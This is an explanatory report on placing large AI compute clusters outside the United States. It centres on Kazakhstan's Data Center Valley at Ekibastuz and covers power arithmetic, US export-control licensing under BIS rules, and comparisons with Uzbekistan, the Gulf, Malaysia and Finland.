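# Siting large AI compute clusters in third countries: export controls, alliances and site conditions

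## What an AI compute cluster is and whose consent it needs

An AI compute cluster is thousands of specialised processors connected by a fast network so that they can train an AI model or run one for users. Most of the world's large clusters are in the United States, whose companies also design most of the chips. In the past few years, companies and governments have begun to put large clusters in third countries, meaning countries other than the United States to which US rules still allow the chips to be exported. Malaysia has several, Armenia has opened one, and a campus called Data Center Valley is under construction at Ekibastuz, in north-eastern Kazakhstan.

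The host country, the state where a cluster is located, can offer land, electricity and a legal system, but not the chips. Those come from a handful of American designers, often only with a US government licence. A cluster project therefore depends on parties that answer to different governments, and any one of these parties can stop it.

### Chips, racks and clusters

An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time, and training and running a neural network consist mostly of such calculations. The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia sells most of them. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. All three companies leave the manufacturing to others. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, finds that chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan provide almost all the computing power behind leading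 AI models.

Operators pack the chips into racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs on about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove all the heat from an AI rack, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. A country with plenty of ordinary data centres may therefore have no hall that can take even one AI rack. The gap is widening, as a design due in 2027 is expected to draw about 600 kilowatts per rack, according to Walton's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*.

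A data centre can contain one cluster or several. In its database of large sites, Epoch AI counts AI buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and stand near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, whether or not a network joins them. A site with 50,000 chips may therefore be one machine that can train a very large model or twenty smaller clusters with twenty tenants, and announcements rarely make clear which.

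### From chips to megawatts

The industry states the size of a site in megawatts, partly because chip counts go out of date quickly and partly because electricity is usually what runs out first. A table in *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, shows power per chip doubling from 700 to 1,400 watts between two generations, and the newer chip does far more work. Nvidia now tells its customers to ask how much AI output they get from each available megawatt instead of how many GPUs fit in the building. Nvidia has an interest in this measure because it sells the more efficient chips, but a power company will also ask about megawatts.

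To get from chips to megawatts, start with the power each chip draws and add what surrounds it. Epoch AI has worked out three multipliers for a frontier AI site at full load. Here they are for 10,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each:

| What the figure includes | Multiplier | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI chips alone | | 14.0 MW |
| Whole servers (ordinary processors, memory, links inside the server) | 1.53 | 21.4 MW |
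| All IT equipment (switches between servers, management machines) | 1.14 | 24.4 MW |
| The whole facility (cooling, lighting, electrical losses) | 1.4 | 34.2 MW |

In total, the site needs about 2.44 times as much power as its chips alone. At that ratio, 100 megawatts would run about 29,000 chips of this type. Epoch AI took the multipliers mostly from Nvidia's reference designs. Real sites vary, especially in cooling, where one type of chiller can be twice as efficient as another.

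The last multiplier is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole facility divided by the power of its IT equipment. At a PUE of 1.4, every megawatt of computing needs another 0.4 megawatts for everything else. This 1.4 is a peak value, at maximum load. Annual averages are lower, and Epoch AI, drawing on a 2024 report on US data centres, gives 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023 and 1.43 for all data centres. A planner needs the peak value to size the grid connection and the average to estimate the electricity bill.

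A site with a good PUE can still be wasteful. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, notes that the ratio leaves out how heavily the chips are used, and it puts typical utilisation in clusters with many clients at 30–40%. Power draw falls much less than utilisation, because idle servers and their cooling keep running. Epoch AI estimates that large AI sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average.

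The Armenian project offers a check on the arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia* reports that Firebird, the cloud company behind the project, plans more than 70,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts by the end of 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 70,000 chips come to about 240 megawatts for the whole facility. The two figures are roughly consistent, since the plan allows for more than 70,000 chips and includes Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which may draw more power. NVIDIA does not specify whether the 300 megawatts cover the entire site or only the IT equipment. If they cover only the IT equipment, a site with a PUE of 1.4 could draw up to 120 megawatts more from the grid.

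Megawatts are also only a loose measure of computing power. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has the most IT power of any site that Epoch AI knows of, at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts but about a third more computing power, equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used older chip) against 818,000 at New Carlisle. The computing power a host country gets from its electricity depends a good deal on which chips the supplier and the US government let it have.

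### Training and inference

Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by running enormous amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers over weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025 and used about half of it for inference and the rest for research and training.

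Both tolerate distance well. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to cross the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. A cluster 5,000 kilometres away adds perhaps 25 milliseconds in each direction, which users of a chatbot or coding assistant will not notice. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games may need a nearer cluster.

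Training and inference differ more in how easily the work can be split. Inference divides easily because an operator can send each user's request to a different rack or country, so even a few thousand chips are useful. In training, the chips constantly exchange results and must advance together. Links between distant sites add points of failure, and partly for this reason Epoch AI expected training at a single site to remain the norm until about 2027. Its forecast was tentative because splitting a training run would let companies use spare power in several places.

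Training tolerates interruption better than inference does. A training job saves its state at intervals and can resume from the last saved copy, so an outage wastes expensive chip time but cuts off no customer. An outage during inference reaches users at once, unless the operator has room at another site to take the traffic. But training also strains the grid. NVIDIA explains that because the chips work in step, the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls together, and the company has begun to build energy storage into its racks to smooth the swings. A host with an unreliable grid may therefore not be better suited to training. I think these constraints favour inference for a first, modest site, provided that a second site can cover for it.

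### Where the world's AI compute stands

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. The figures come from Epoch AI, which traced chips through customs records. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chip models. All other countries together have less than a fifth of the computing power.

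Ownership looks much the same. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that compute is abroad. In an Oxford University count by operator, cited in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

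Third countries already host large AI compute clusters. In November 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Four of the five largest were in the United States, and the fifth was DayOne Nusajaya in the Malaysian state of Johor, with 473 megawatts. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the roughly 60 largest sites in the summer.

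All these shares can shift quickly. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues, quarterly chip sales will provide about six times as much computing power when a cluster opens as when it was announced two years earlier.

These figures don't show who uses the chips. Customers can use many large systems remotely, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns against inferring the user from the location. Malaysia is the standard example. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that the country had recently added around three gigawatts of capacity, and he attributed much of it to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and other Chinese companies. Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, asked whether huge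 AI facilities on the plains of Kazakhstan were in the American interest.

### Why US law applies to chips in Asia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses chip exports under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Part 734* applies the regulations to all goods of US origin, wherever they are, and defines the transactions that may need permission. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. If a company in Ekibastuz sold its racks to another Kazakh company, that would be a transfer even if the racks never left the building.

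The foreign direct product rule can bring a chip under US rules even if it never enters the United States, as when a Taiwanese foundry ships it straight to Kazakhstan. The rule applies if the chip belongs to a listed class of advanced processors and is the direct product of listed US technology or software. A chip also qualifies if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is a product of such technology. The leading AI chips meet this test because their designers and makers depend on American software and tools. For advanced AI chips the rule covers every destination, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, confirms that BIS kept this scope when it rewrote the licence requirements in November 2026. Whether a chip under US rules needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will use it and what for.

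Export controls are harder to enforce abroad, since BIS has no police in countries such as Kazakhstan. BIS may carry out checks there before it grants a licence and after the chips arrive, but it undertakes to respect the host's laws as far as possible. It can also use software keys to enforce its rules. Where hardware needs a licence, so does the key that lets a customer use it or renews that right. If BIS later imposes a licence requirement on a customer, future keys will need a licence as well.

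The law is less settled when a customer only rents the chips. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence when a foreign data centre begins to supply large amounts of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS considers this change of use an in-country transfer. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed, and doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. A court may agree, but an operator that relies on this before a ruling risks losing its supply of chips.

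### Who has to agree, and in what order

Seven parties can stop a project, and most of them can still damage it after it opens. The table lists them roughly in the order in which their consent is worth seeking. The operator comes first because it is usually the one asking the others for consent.

| Party | What it can block before opening | What it can do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Choose another country | Move customers and new investment elsewhere |
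| Host government | Refuse land, permits or import clearance | Change taxes, data law or energy priorities |
| Power company | Refuse or delay the grid connection | Cut supply in a shortage |
| Customers | Decline to commit to capacity | Leave when the contract ends |
| Chip supplier | Refuse or delay delivery | Withhold parts, software or the next generation of chips |
| US government | Deny a licence or attach conditions | Inspect, demand a new licence, stop further deliveries |
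| Lenders and investors | Withhold the money | Call in loans if the operator breaks their terms |

One company may fill several of these roles. In Armenia, Nvidia supplies the chips and intends to invest in Firebird. The American cloud company CoreWeave has already invested, and the AI company Perplexity is an early customer. Such overlap means fewer negotiations, but Firebird would lose both chips and capital if it fell out with Nvidia. A host could not easily turn to China instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

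The host government and the power company come early because their answers are easy to get and everyone else will ask about them. Customers come before the chip order for legal as well as commercial reasons. WilmerHale explains that under the November 2026 rule, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a violation if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information to verify that its use of the chips is lawful. A supplier will therefore want to know who the customers are before it ships. If the project needs a licence, the application can then describe the actual site and its users.

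Lenders are the last to consent and cause most of the difficulty. They want a licence, a power contract and a large customer in place before they release money, while the customer wants proof that the chips will arrive. The parties usually resolve this by negotiating in parallel and signing contracts that take effect only once the licence does. An operator in a hurry can also start building before the licence is granted. IT equipment is the largest expense in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI, so an operator refused a licence at that stage would have an empty building but would not owe money for unused chips.

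The same sequence helps readers judge an announcement. A memorandum between a minister and a chip company shows that two of the seven parties are interested. A signed grid connection, a named customer and an export licence are much stronger evidence that a cluster will open.

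## Why Kazakhstan and its neighbours are considered

Kazakhstan can offer an operator a large site beside a power station, a government that wants the business and a US export authorisation. It is in some ways an odd choice, because it has a small data centre industry, it used more electricity than it generated in 2025, and most of its internet traffic passes through Russia.

### What puts a country on a shortlist

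Six questions will reduce a long list of countries to the few worth visiting:

- Can the site get dependable power within about two years?
- Is there enough land close to that power?
- Do US rules let the chips in and, if they need a licence, is Washington likely to grant one?
- Will the terms on tax, power and data last as long as the contracts?
- Can customers reach the site with an acceptable delay, and by more than one network route?
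- Does the government want the project enough to clear obstacles for it?

A developer immediately rules out a country without power or a route to a licence, because spending more can't quickly secure either. The other four questions involve trade-offs. A developer can pay for a second cable, or accept a weaker legal system in return for an earlier opening.

Cheap electricity is not on the list, although hosts advertise it heavily, because electricity costs little compared with the revenue officials expect. Prices at Ekibastuz start at 2.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan builds $5 billion AI data center hub in Ekibastuz*. A 250-megawatt complex running day and night would use about 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Says $10 Billion AI Data Center Project Is Moving Into Deployment* (2026). At the starting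 price, that electricity would cost about $55 million a year. Officials expect the cluster to earn at least $3 billion a year, so doubling the electricity price would take less than 2% of revenue, while opening a year late would lose a full year's revenue.

### Why developers look abroad and why hosts want them

The usual markets are crowded. The United States had about 3,000 data centres in April 2026 and roughly 1,500 more in approval or construction, according to Pew Research Center figures in Asharq Al-Awsat's *ترمب يلوّح بـ«ضريبة هائلة» على شركات أميركية تبني مراكز بيانات بالخارج*. Each large data centre needs a grid connection, and where power lines and power stations have no spare capacity, a developer may wait years for new ones.

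American voters have also backed limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures on the subject decided by 20 November, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

On 20 November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centres abroad. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, replied four days later that he saw no change in US rules and that Kazakhstan was building the data centre itself (Interfax, *Казахстан пока не видит рисков для реализации проекта "Долина ЦОДов"*). Kazakhstan's role as builder is only partly reassuring, because Firebird, the company that is supposed to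 pay for the chips, is American.

Kazakhstan is interested in hosting a cluster because its economy depends largely on oil, gas and minerals, and a cluster would let it sell electricity to distant customers in the form of computing. Bagdat Mussin, chairman of the state-run telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, describes the project as turning Ekibastuz coal into "digital export revenue". The country exported $1.1 billion of IT services in 2025, according to Trend's *Kazakhstan secures $10B for AI Data Center Valley backed by NVIDIA*, so another $3 billion would nearly quadruple the total.

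The local benefits are smaller. Ekibastuz lost more than 1,000 residents in 2025, and officials expect the new facilities to provide just over 250 permanent jobs. In Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan’s Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions*, Zhakyp Khairushev of the national chamber of entrepreneurs argues that cheap power should support domestic computing, research and cloud services. Otherwise, a foreign company could use the tax breaks, export the computing and keep most of the value.

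### Data Center Valley from January to November 2026

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev announced the Valley in January 2026. The AI ministry chose Ekibastuz for its power stations and existing industry, and began with 200 hectares, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan in Talks With Global Tech Giants for Data Center Valley*. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances 1 GW Data Center Valley Project in Ekibastuz* (2026) reports that by late February the allocation had grown to 1,400 hectares, with four 50-megawatt AI data centres planned. Most of that land is probably a reserve, since The Times of Central Asia reported in July that the regional government had allocated 177 hectares, 124 of them for the opening phase.

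Kazakhtelecom became the operator and bought a 215-megawatt substation. By April the project's backers had talked to more than 20 large cloud companies from the United States, China and India and found preliminary demand for over 100 megawatts, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan. Excavation was under way by late May.

The agreements that made the project known abroad followed on 15 June. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley* announced them as a $10 billion package signed by the government, Firebird and Nvidia. It lists two documents, and Nvidia signed neither:

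- The AI ministry and Firebird signed a strategic cooperation agreement, a framework for working together that includes a research laboratory in Astana.
- Kazakhtelecom's subsidiary KT-Telecom and Firebird signed a binding term sheet on technical and organisational matters.

A term sheet sets out the main points of a contract that the parties have yet to write, so "binding" suggests a firmer commitment than they have made. Horrigan (2026), in *AI's New Great Game in the Caspian*, finds no binding investment in the agreements and considers Kazakhtelecom's planned $1 billion for infrastructure the most identifiable commitment. Firebird called the agreements a foundation for future collaboration and gave no investment figure.

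The companies' roles are clearer than the project's finances. Kazakhtelecom provides the power, cooling and telecoms, Firebird's Kazakh unit finances the AI hardware, and Nvidia supplies the GPUs. Kazakhstan will lease out capacity. Kazakhtelecom's project manager has promised that neither Kazakh companies nor the security services will have access to tenants' data. Investors may get take-or-pay contracts of 10 to 20 years, under which they pay for reserved power whether or not they use it.

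Another company, Transtelecom, planned in June to buy almost 400 billion tenge (about $860 million) of construction and related services for a data centre at the site. Zhdanov reports in *Transtelecom To Spend Nearly 400 Billion Tenge On Data Center In Ekibastuz* that the details appeared on the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange. I give this more weight than the $10 billion because we know the buyer, the two sellers and the purpose, though it too was a plan to sign deals.

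*Kazakhstan Emerges as Firebird AI Market With Data Center Valley Project* (Kemelova, 2026) reported in August that BIS had authorised the technology exports. By October Kazakhtelecom was describing all 215 megawatts of the first phase as reserved, but it has not named the customers or disclosed what they have paid.

Trend's *Kazakhstan signs data center deals with Gaw Capital, Boosteroid, Firebird*, the newest progress report, stated in November that builders had reached the foundations of the first data centre and finished 70% of the excavation for the second, which is Firebird's. Firebird points to its speed in Armenia, where it took just over six months to go from initial construction to being ready for equipment. But that phase was designed for 18 megawatts, and the one at Ekibastuz is about nine times as large.

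The November report also covers preliminary agreements with Firebird, the Hong Kong investor Gaw Capital and the cloud gaming company Boosteroid for a second phase. Talks continue with three more companies, including the AI company Aleria, which has signed a memorandum of understanding, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Trilateral Memorandum of Understanding Signed to Advance Data Center Valley Project*. Such a memorandum normally records an intention and does not bind the parties.

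### Making sense of the megawatts and the billions

Officials have given so many figures for the Valley that two accurate reports can seem to contradict each other. Most of the figures refer to different parts or stages of the site:

| Figure | What it refers to |
| --- | --- |
| 50 MW | The first building, due in June 2027; apparently the one listed at 68 MW since November |
| 125 MW | Firebird's first building in the June plan; probably the one now listed at 164 MW and due in the third quarter of 2027 |
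| 215 MW | The substation, and also the first-phase capacity described as reserved |
| 250 MW | Two buildings of 125 MW, which the June plan put in 2027 and 2028 |
| 300 MW | The power that officials call available now; also roughly the total for the three buildings due in 2027 (68, 164 and 72 MW) |
| 1 GW | The whole site, now planned for 2029 |
| $5 billion | The first 125 MW, including $1 billion from Kazakhtelecom |
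| $10 billion | The first phase plus another $5 billion for a larger cluster |
| $30 billion | An early estimate for the whole site |

The 50 and 68 megawatt figures may describe a building of the same size, with 50 covering only the IT equipment and 68 the whole facility. If so, the ratio of total power to IT power is 1.36, close to the peak overhead of 1.4 that Epoch AI uses. Firebird's figures of 125 and 164 megawatts give a ratio of 1.31. Kazakhtelecom has not confirmed this interpretation, and Orda.kz also found it unclear whether the 300 megawatts covers the whole facility or only the servers.

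The chip count partly supports this. Madiyev expects 100,000 GPUs, which at 1.4 kilowatts each would draw 140 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the network switches raise the IT power to about 244 megawatts, and cooling and electrical losses bring the facility's total to about 342. The cluster would fit if the site had 250 megawatts for IT equipment, but not if it had 250 megawatts in total. The first 125 megawatts would be too little in either case. Kazakhtelecom itself plans just over 1,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs in the Ekibastuz region for 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Kazakhstan targets Europe’s AI market with major data centre plans*, so nearly all of the 100,000 would have to come from Firebird or other tenants.

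Most of the planned 1 gigawatt still lacks a final contract. The three buildings due in 2027 account for 304 megawatts, preliminary agreements for another 480 and continuing talks for 240, for a total of 1,024. Officials have nevertheless shortened the schedule. In July they expected the later centres to open between 2029 and 2033, but in November they expected the full gigawatt by 2029.

The investment figures were roughly consistent at first. Both $5 billion for 125 megawatts and $10 billion for 250 come to $40 million a megawatt, and the early estimate for the whole site comes to $30 million a megawatt. But in July Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov described more than $10 billion as foreign investment already attracted, although the June figure included $1 billion from Kazakhtelecom and had no published payment schedule. Profit.kz's October article *Жаслан Мадиев ознакомился с ходом строительства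 Data Center Valley в Экибастузе* gives the expected total as $10 billion in one paragraph and $5 billion in another. KPMG has since estimated $115 billion over 20 years of operation, which is not comparable with the other figures.

The revenue forecast is also hard to meet. To earn $3 billion a year from 100,000 GPUs, the owners would have to average about $3.40 per GPU per hour over the whole year, including the hours when a GPU is not rented.

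### Freedom Holding's project in Astana

Kazakhstan has a second large project, with a different backer. In November 2025 Freedom Holding, a financial group listed on Nasdaq, agreed with the AI ministry to develop a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub" using Nvidia equipment, on a site with 100 megawatts of available power. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Collaborative Effort to Advance Central Asia’s AI Infrastructure* cautiously called the project "anticipated" and Freedom its intended main financier.

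Freedom's Akashi campus in Astana is more tangible. Its planned capacity is also 100 megawatts, and the two announcements may overlap. The first building was 81% complete in November 2026 and should open in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Trend's *Kazakhstan's AKASHI data center to launch with 100 MW capacity in 2027*. The wider programme costs 333 billion tenge, or about $729 million. Freedom's chief executive said in October that the group would soon complete its order for a first cluster of Nvidia B300 chips, which it will rent to businesses and developers.

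Akashi is designed to keep running through equipment failures and maintenance, and the public grid can't guarantee the supply this requires. Meirkhanova (2026) reports in *Power, Pathways, and Policy* that the operator is considering its own power plant of up to 1 gigawatt.

### Uzbekistan's offer and the smaller neighbours

Uzbekistan has published the most explicit terms in the region. A presidential decree of October 2025 offers them to foreign investors in Karakalpakstan, a republic in the country's north-west, for AI and data projects worth more than $100 million. UzA's *Uzbekistan offers tax-free regime for $100 mln AI and data projects* sets out the package:

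- Investors pay no customs duty or value-added tax on imported servers, GPUs and cooling systems that Uzbekistan doesn't make.
- Companies registered with the national IT Park pay no profit, property or land tax until 2040, and their foreign shareholders pay no tax on dividends.
- Electricity costs a fixed 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, before value-added tax.
- The state pays for outside power, water, gas, road and fibre connections if investors put in at least 25% of their own capital.

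In return, operators must cut consumption by 20% in peak hours and install batteries covering 30–35% of their load. A 100-megawatt site would have to draw 20 megawatts less from the grid at the peak, and a 30-megawatt battery could supply the difference without slowing the chips. Covering a four-hour peak would take at least 80 megawatt-hours of storage, and the investor has to add the cost of that storage to the price of power, which is already twice the lowest rate at Ekibastuz.

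Uzbekistan has built less. In December 2025 the Saudi company DataVolt was building a 12-megawatt facility in Karakalpakstan, and two clusters planned with Nvidia would total about 1 megawatt, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Turns from Pipelines to Processors* (2025). A site drawing 12 megawatts in total could run about 3,500 current GPUs, since only about 40% of the power reaches the chips. The announced projects are much larger. Meirkhanova lists a DataVolt commitment of more than €4.6 billion by 2030 and a $3.5 billion GPU centre by Shanghai LinkWise. Yet the government's target for foreign investment in AI and digital infrastructure by 2030 is just over $1 billion, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Introduces Tax Incentives for AI and Data Center Projects*, so the government may not expect all of this money to arrive. As a Chinese company, LinkWise would also need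 US permission to use advanced American chips.

The remaining neighbours are not yet candidates for a large cluster. Tajikistan has created a special zone called Area AI, but its networks meet at a single internet exchange with fewer than ten active members. The Chinese company Inspur Yunzhou is investing in a big-data project in Kyrgyzstan. Meirkhanova's survey mentions no project in Turkmenistan.

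### Whether this amounts to a hub

Sceptics accept that Kazakhstan leads its region but doubt that the region is very important. The analyst Robert Cutler wrote in The Times of Central Asia in December 2025 that a "hub" in Central Asia means reliable campuses of tens of megawatts, much smaller than the cloud centres of Europe or Southeast Asia. He expected the first tenants to be state agencies, local banks and telecoms companies, with a few regional firms.

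Kazakhtelecom had 25 megawatts of data centre capacity and a 47% market share in April 2026, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands Supercomputer and Data Center to Boost National AI Infrastructure*. If that is a share of capacity, the whole country had little more than 50 megawatts. 98% of its customers are residents of Kazakhstan, according to BAQ.KZ's *Новый суперкомпьютер в Казахстане запустят 1 декабря* (2026). None of the world's largest cloud companies runs a cloud region in Central Asia.

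Cutler wrote a month before the Valley's launch. Its three buildings alone would have twelve times Kazakhtelecom's April capacity, but they don't disprove his argument until they are running. He proposed judging the country by how much capacity is operating and how reliably, whether it has users beyond the state and a few local firms, and whether there is progress on data law, investment law and export licences. Kazakhstan has since obtained an export authorisation. The best further evidence against his view would be a named foreign customer with a long contract. Tokayev has mentioned Amazon and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, but nobody has disclosed what either will do.

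The government seems to share some of the doubt. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan seeks to avoid commissioning delays in data center projects* reports that on 24 November Bektenov warned against completed data centres standing idle for lack of infrastructure or demand. He gave ministries and investors two months to agree on an opening schedule that takes account of power, grid connections and use, though it would have been better to do this before promising a gigawatt.

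### How the alternatives compare

A developer looking at Kazakhstan will probably also look at the Gulf, Malaysia and northern Europe. Malaysia has by far the most capacity of the candidates outside the Gulf, about 1.14 gigawatts by one public estimate in BAQ.KZ's *Первый дата-центр Data Center Valley в Экибастузе*, but it has just become harder to supply. The November 2026 rule added Malaysia and four other countries to the roughly 40 where advanced GPUs need a licence whoever the buyer is, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Nvidia then paused some orders in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

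Projects can also be delayed in rich, stable countries such as Finland, the Nordic example here. Google announced €13 billion of AI infrastructure there in September, but in October work stopped at two of the three data centres over the clearing of more than 300 hectares of forest.

The entries below are broad judgements, and a particular site may do better or worse than its column.

| | Central Asia | Gulf states | Malaysia | Finland |
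| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power soon | Enough for the first buildings at Ekibastuz; doubtful beyond them | Plentiful gas and solar | Grid already serves very large sites | Reliable grid; waits vary by place |
| Land | Plentiful | Plentiful | Available near existing sites | Available, but clearing forest can halt work |
| Route to a US licence | Needed; Kazakhstan has an authorisation | Needed; depends on close ties with Washington | Needed since November 2026; some orders on hold | No country-wide requirement |
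| Political stability | Strong presidential backing, short record with foreign cloud companies | Stable governments, but exposed to conflict with Iran | Stable, but caught between US rules and Chinese customers | High |
| Distance to customers | Long routes, mostly through Russia | Sea cables towards Europe and Asia | Next door to Singapore | Close to the rest of Europe |
| Government support | Tax breaks, land and infrastructure | State-backed money as well as sites | Welcoming | Welcoming, within strict environmental rules |

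Malaysia and Kazakhstan now both need licences for advanced chips, so Malaysia has lost an advantage. But this helps Kazakhstan less than it might seem to, because much of Malaysia's business came from Chinese companies renting American chips, and the new rule also restricts large rentals to those companies at Ekibastuz.

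## How to tell whether US export rules require a licence

Anyone who wants to install advanced American AI chips at Ekibastuz needs a US licence, and that includes American companies. The same chips can go to Finland without one, unless the buyer belongs to a company from China, Russia or another restricted country, or such a company will use a lot of the computing power. Four questions settle most cases under the rules in force since 19 November 2026:

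1. Is the chip on the control list?
2. Does every buyer in the destination country need a licence?
3. Does the buyer, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, have its headquarters in a restricted country?
4. Who will use the computing power?

A chip on the list needs a licence if the answer to question 2 or 3 is yes, or if the answer to question 4 includes a large restricted customer. All four questions are worth answering even after the first yes, because ownership and customers affect whether BIS will grant the licence, and a change of customers can require a new licence years after the chips arrive.

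### Is the chip on the control list?

Exporters classify their goods by a code called the Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists more than a dozen other codes for related equipment, software and technology. The supplier knows the code, so a buyer should start by asking for it.

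Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula for TPP as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The rate is doubled because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 times 16 is roughly its official TPP of 15,832. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP.

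Every chip a large new cluster is likely to use is far above the limit. In 2024, BIS created an exception that lets some weaker chips go to D:1 and D:4 countries without a licence, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), but it covers only chips that are not used in data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a 3A090 chip subject to US rules remains so even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

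### Does every buyer in the country need a licence?

BIS sorts destinations into Country Groups. Group D contains five lists of countries that raise concerns: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear weapons, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missiles and D:5 for US arms embargoes. Exporting advanced AI chips to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 requires a licence, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, which BIS treats more favourably.

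BIS's official table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, lists Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Armenia in Country Groups D:1 and D:3. The D:1 listing creates the licence requirement for AI chips. None of the six is in D:5, so they are not embargoed destinations. Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan were already in both D:1 and D:3 in the 2011 version, so the listings are not a judgement on the countries' data centres. Kazakhstan is also in A:4, the list of countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but this does not lift the requirement.

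The November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In these five countries, no licence is needed to ship to a recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination. This exclusion does not apply to Kazakhstan, so Malaysia has kept most of its advantage for American operators. An American cloud company can ship chips to its own building in Johor without a licence but must apply for one to ship them to Ekibastuz.

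In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips. But BIS kept the requirement and exempted only government agencies and listed companies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Two of the listed companies are based in the UAE and must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. Everyone else in the UAE needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, according to Legal 500.

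| Destination | Why it is or isn't covered | Who can do without a licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central Asian states and Armenia | D:1 | Nobody, including US companies |
| Saudi Arabia and Qatar | D:4 | Nobody, including US companies |
| UAE | Separate requirement, despite A:5 status | The government and approved companies |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Added in November 2026 | US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries |
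| Finland | A:5, and not in Group D | Most buyers |

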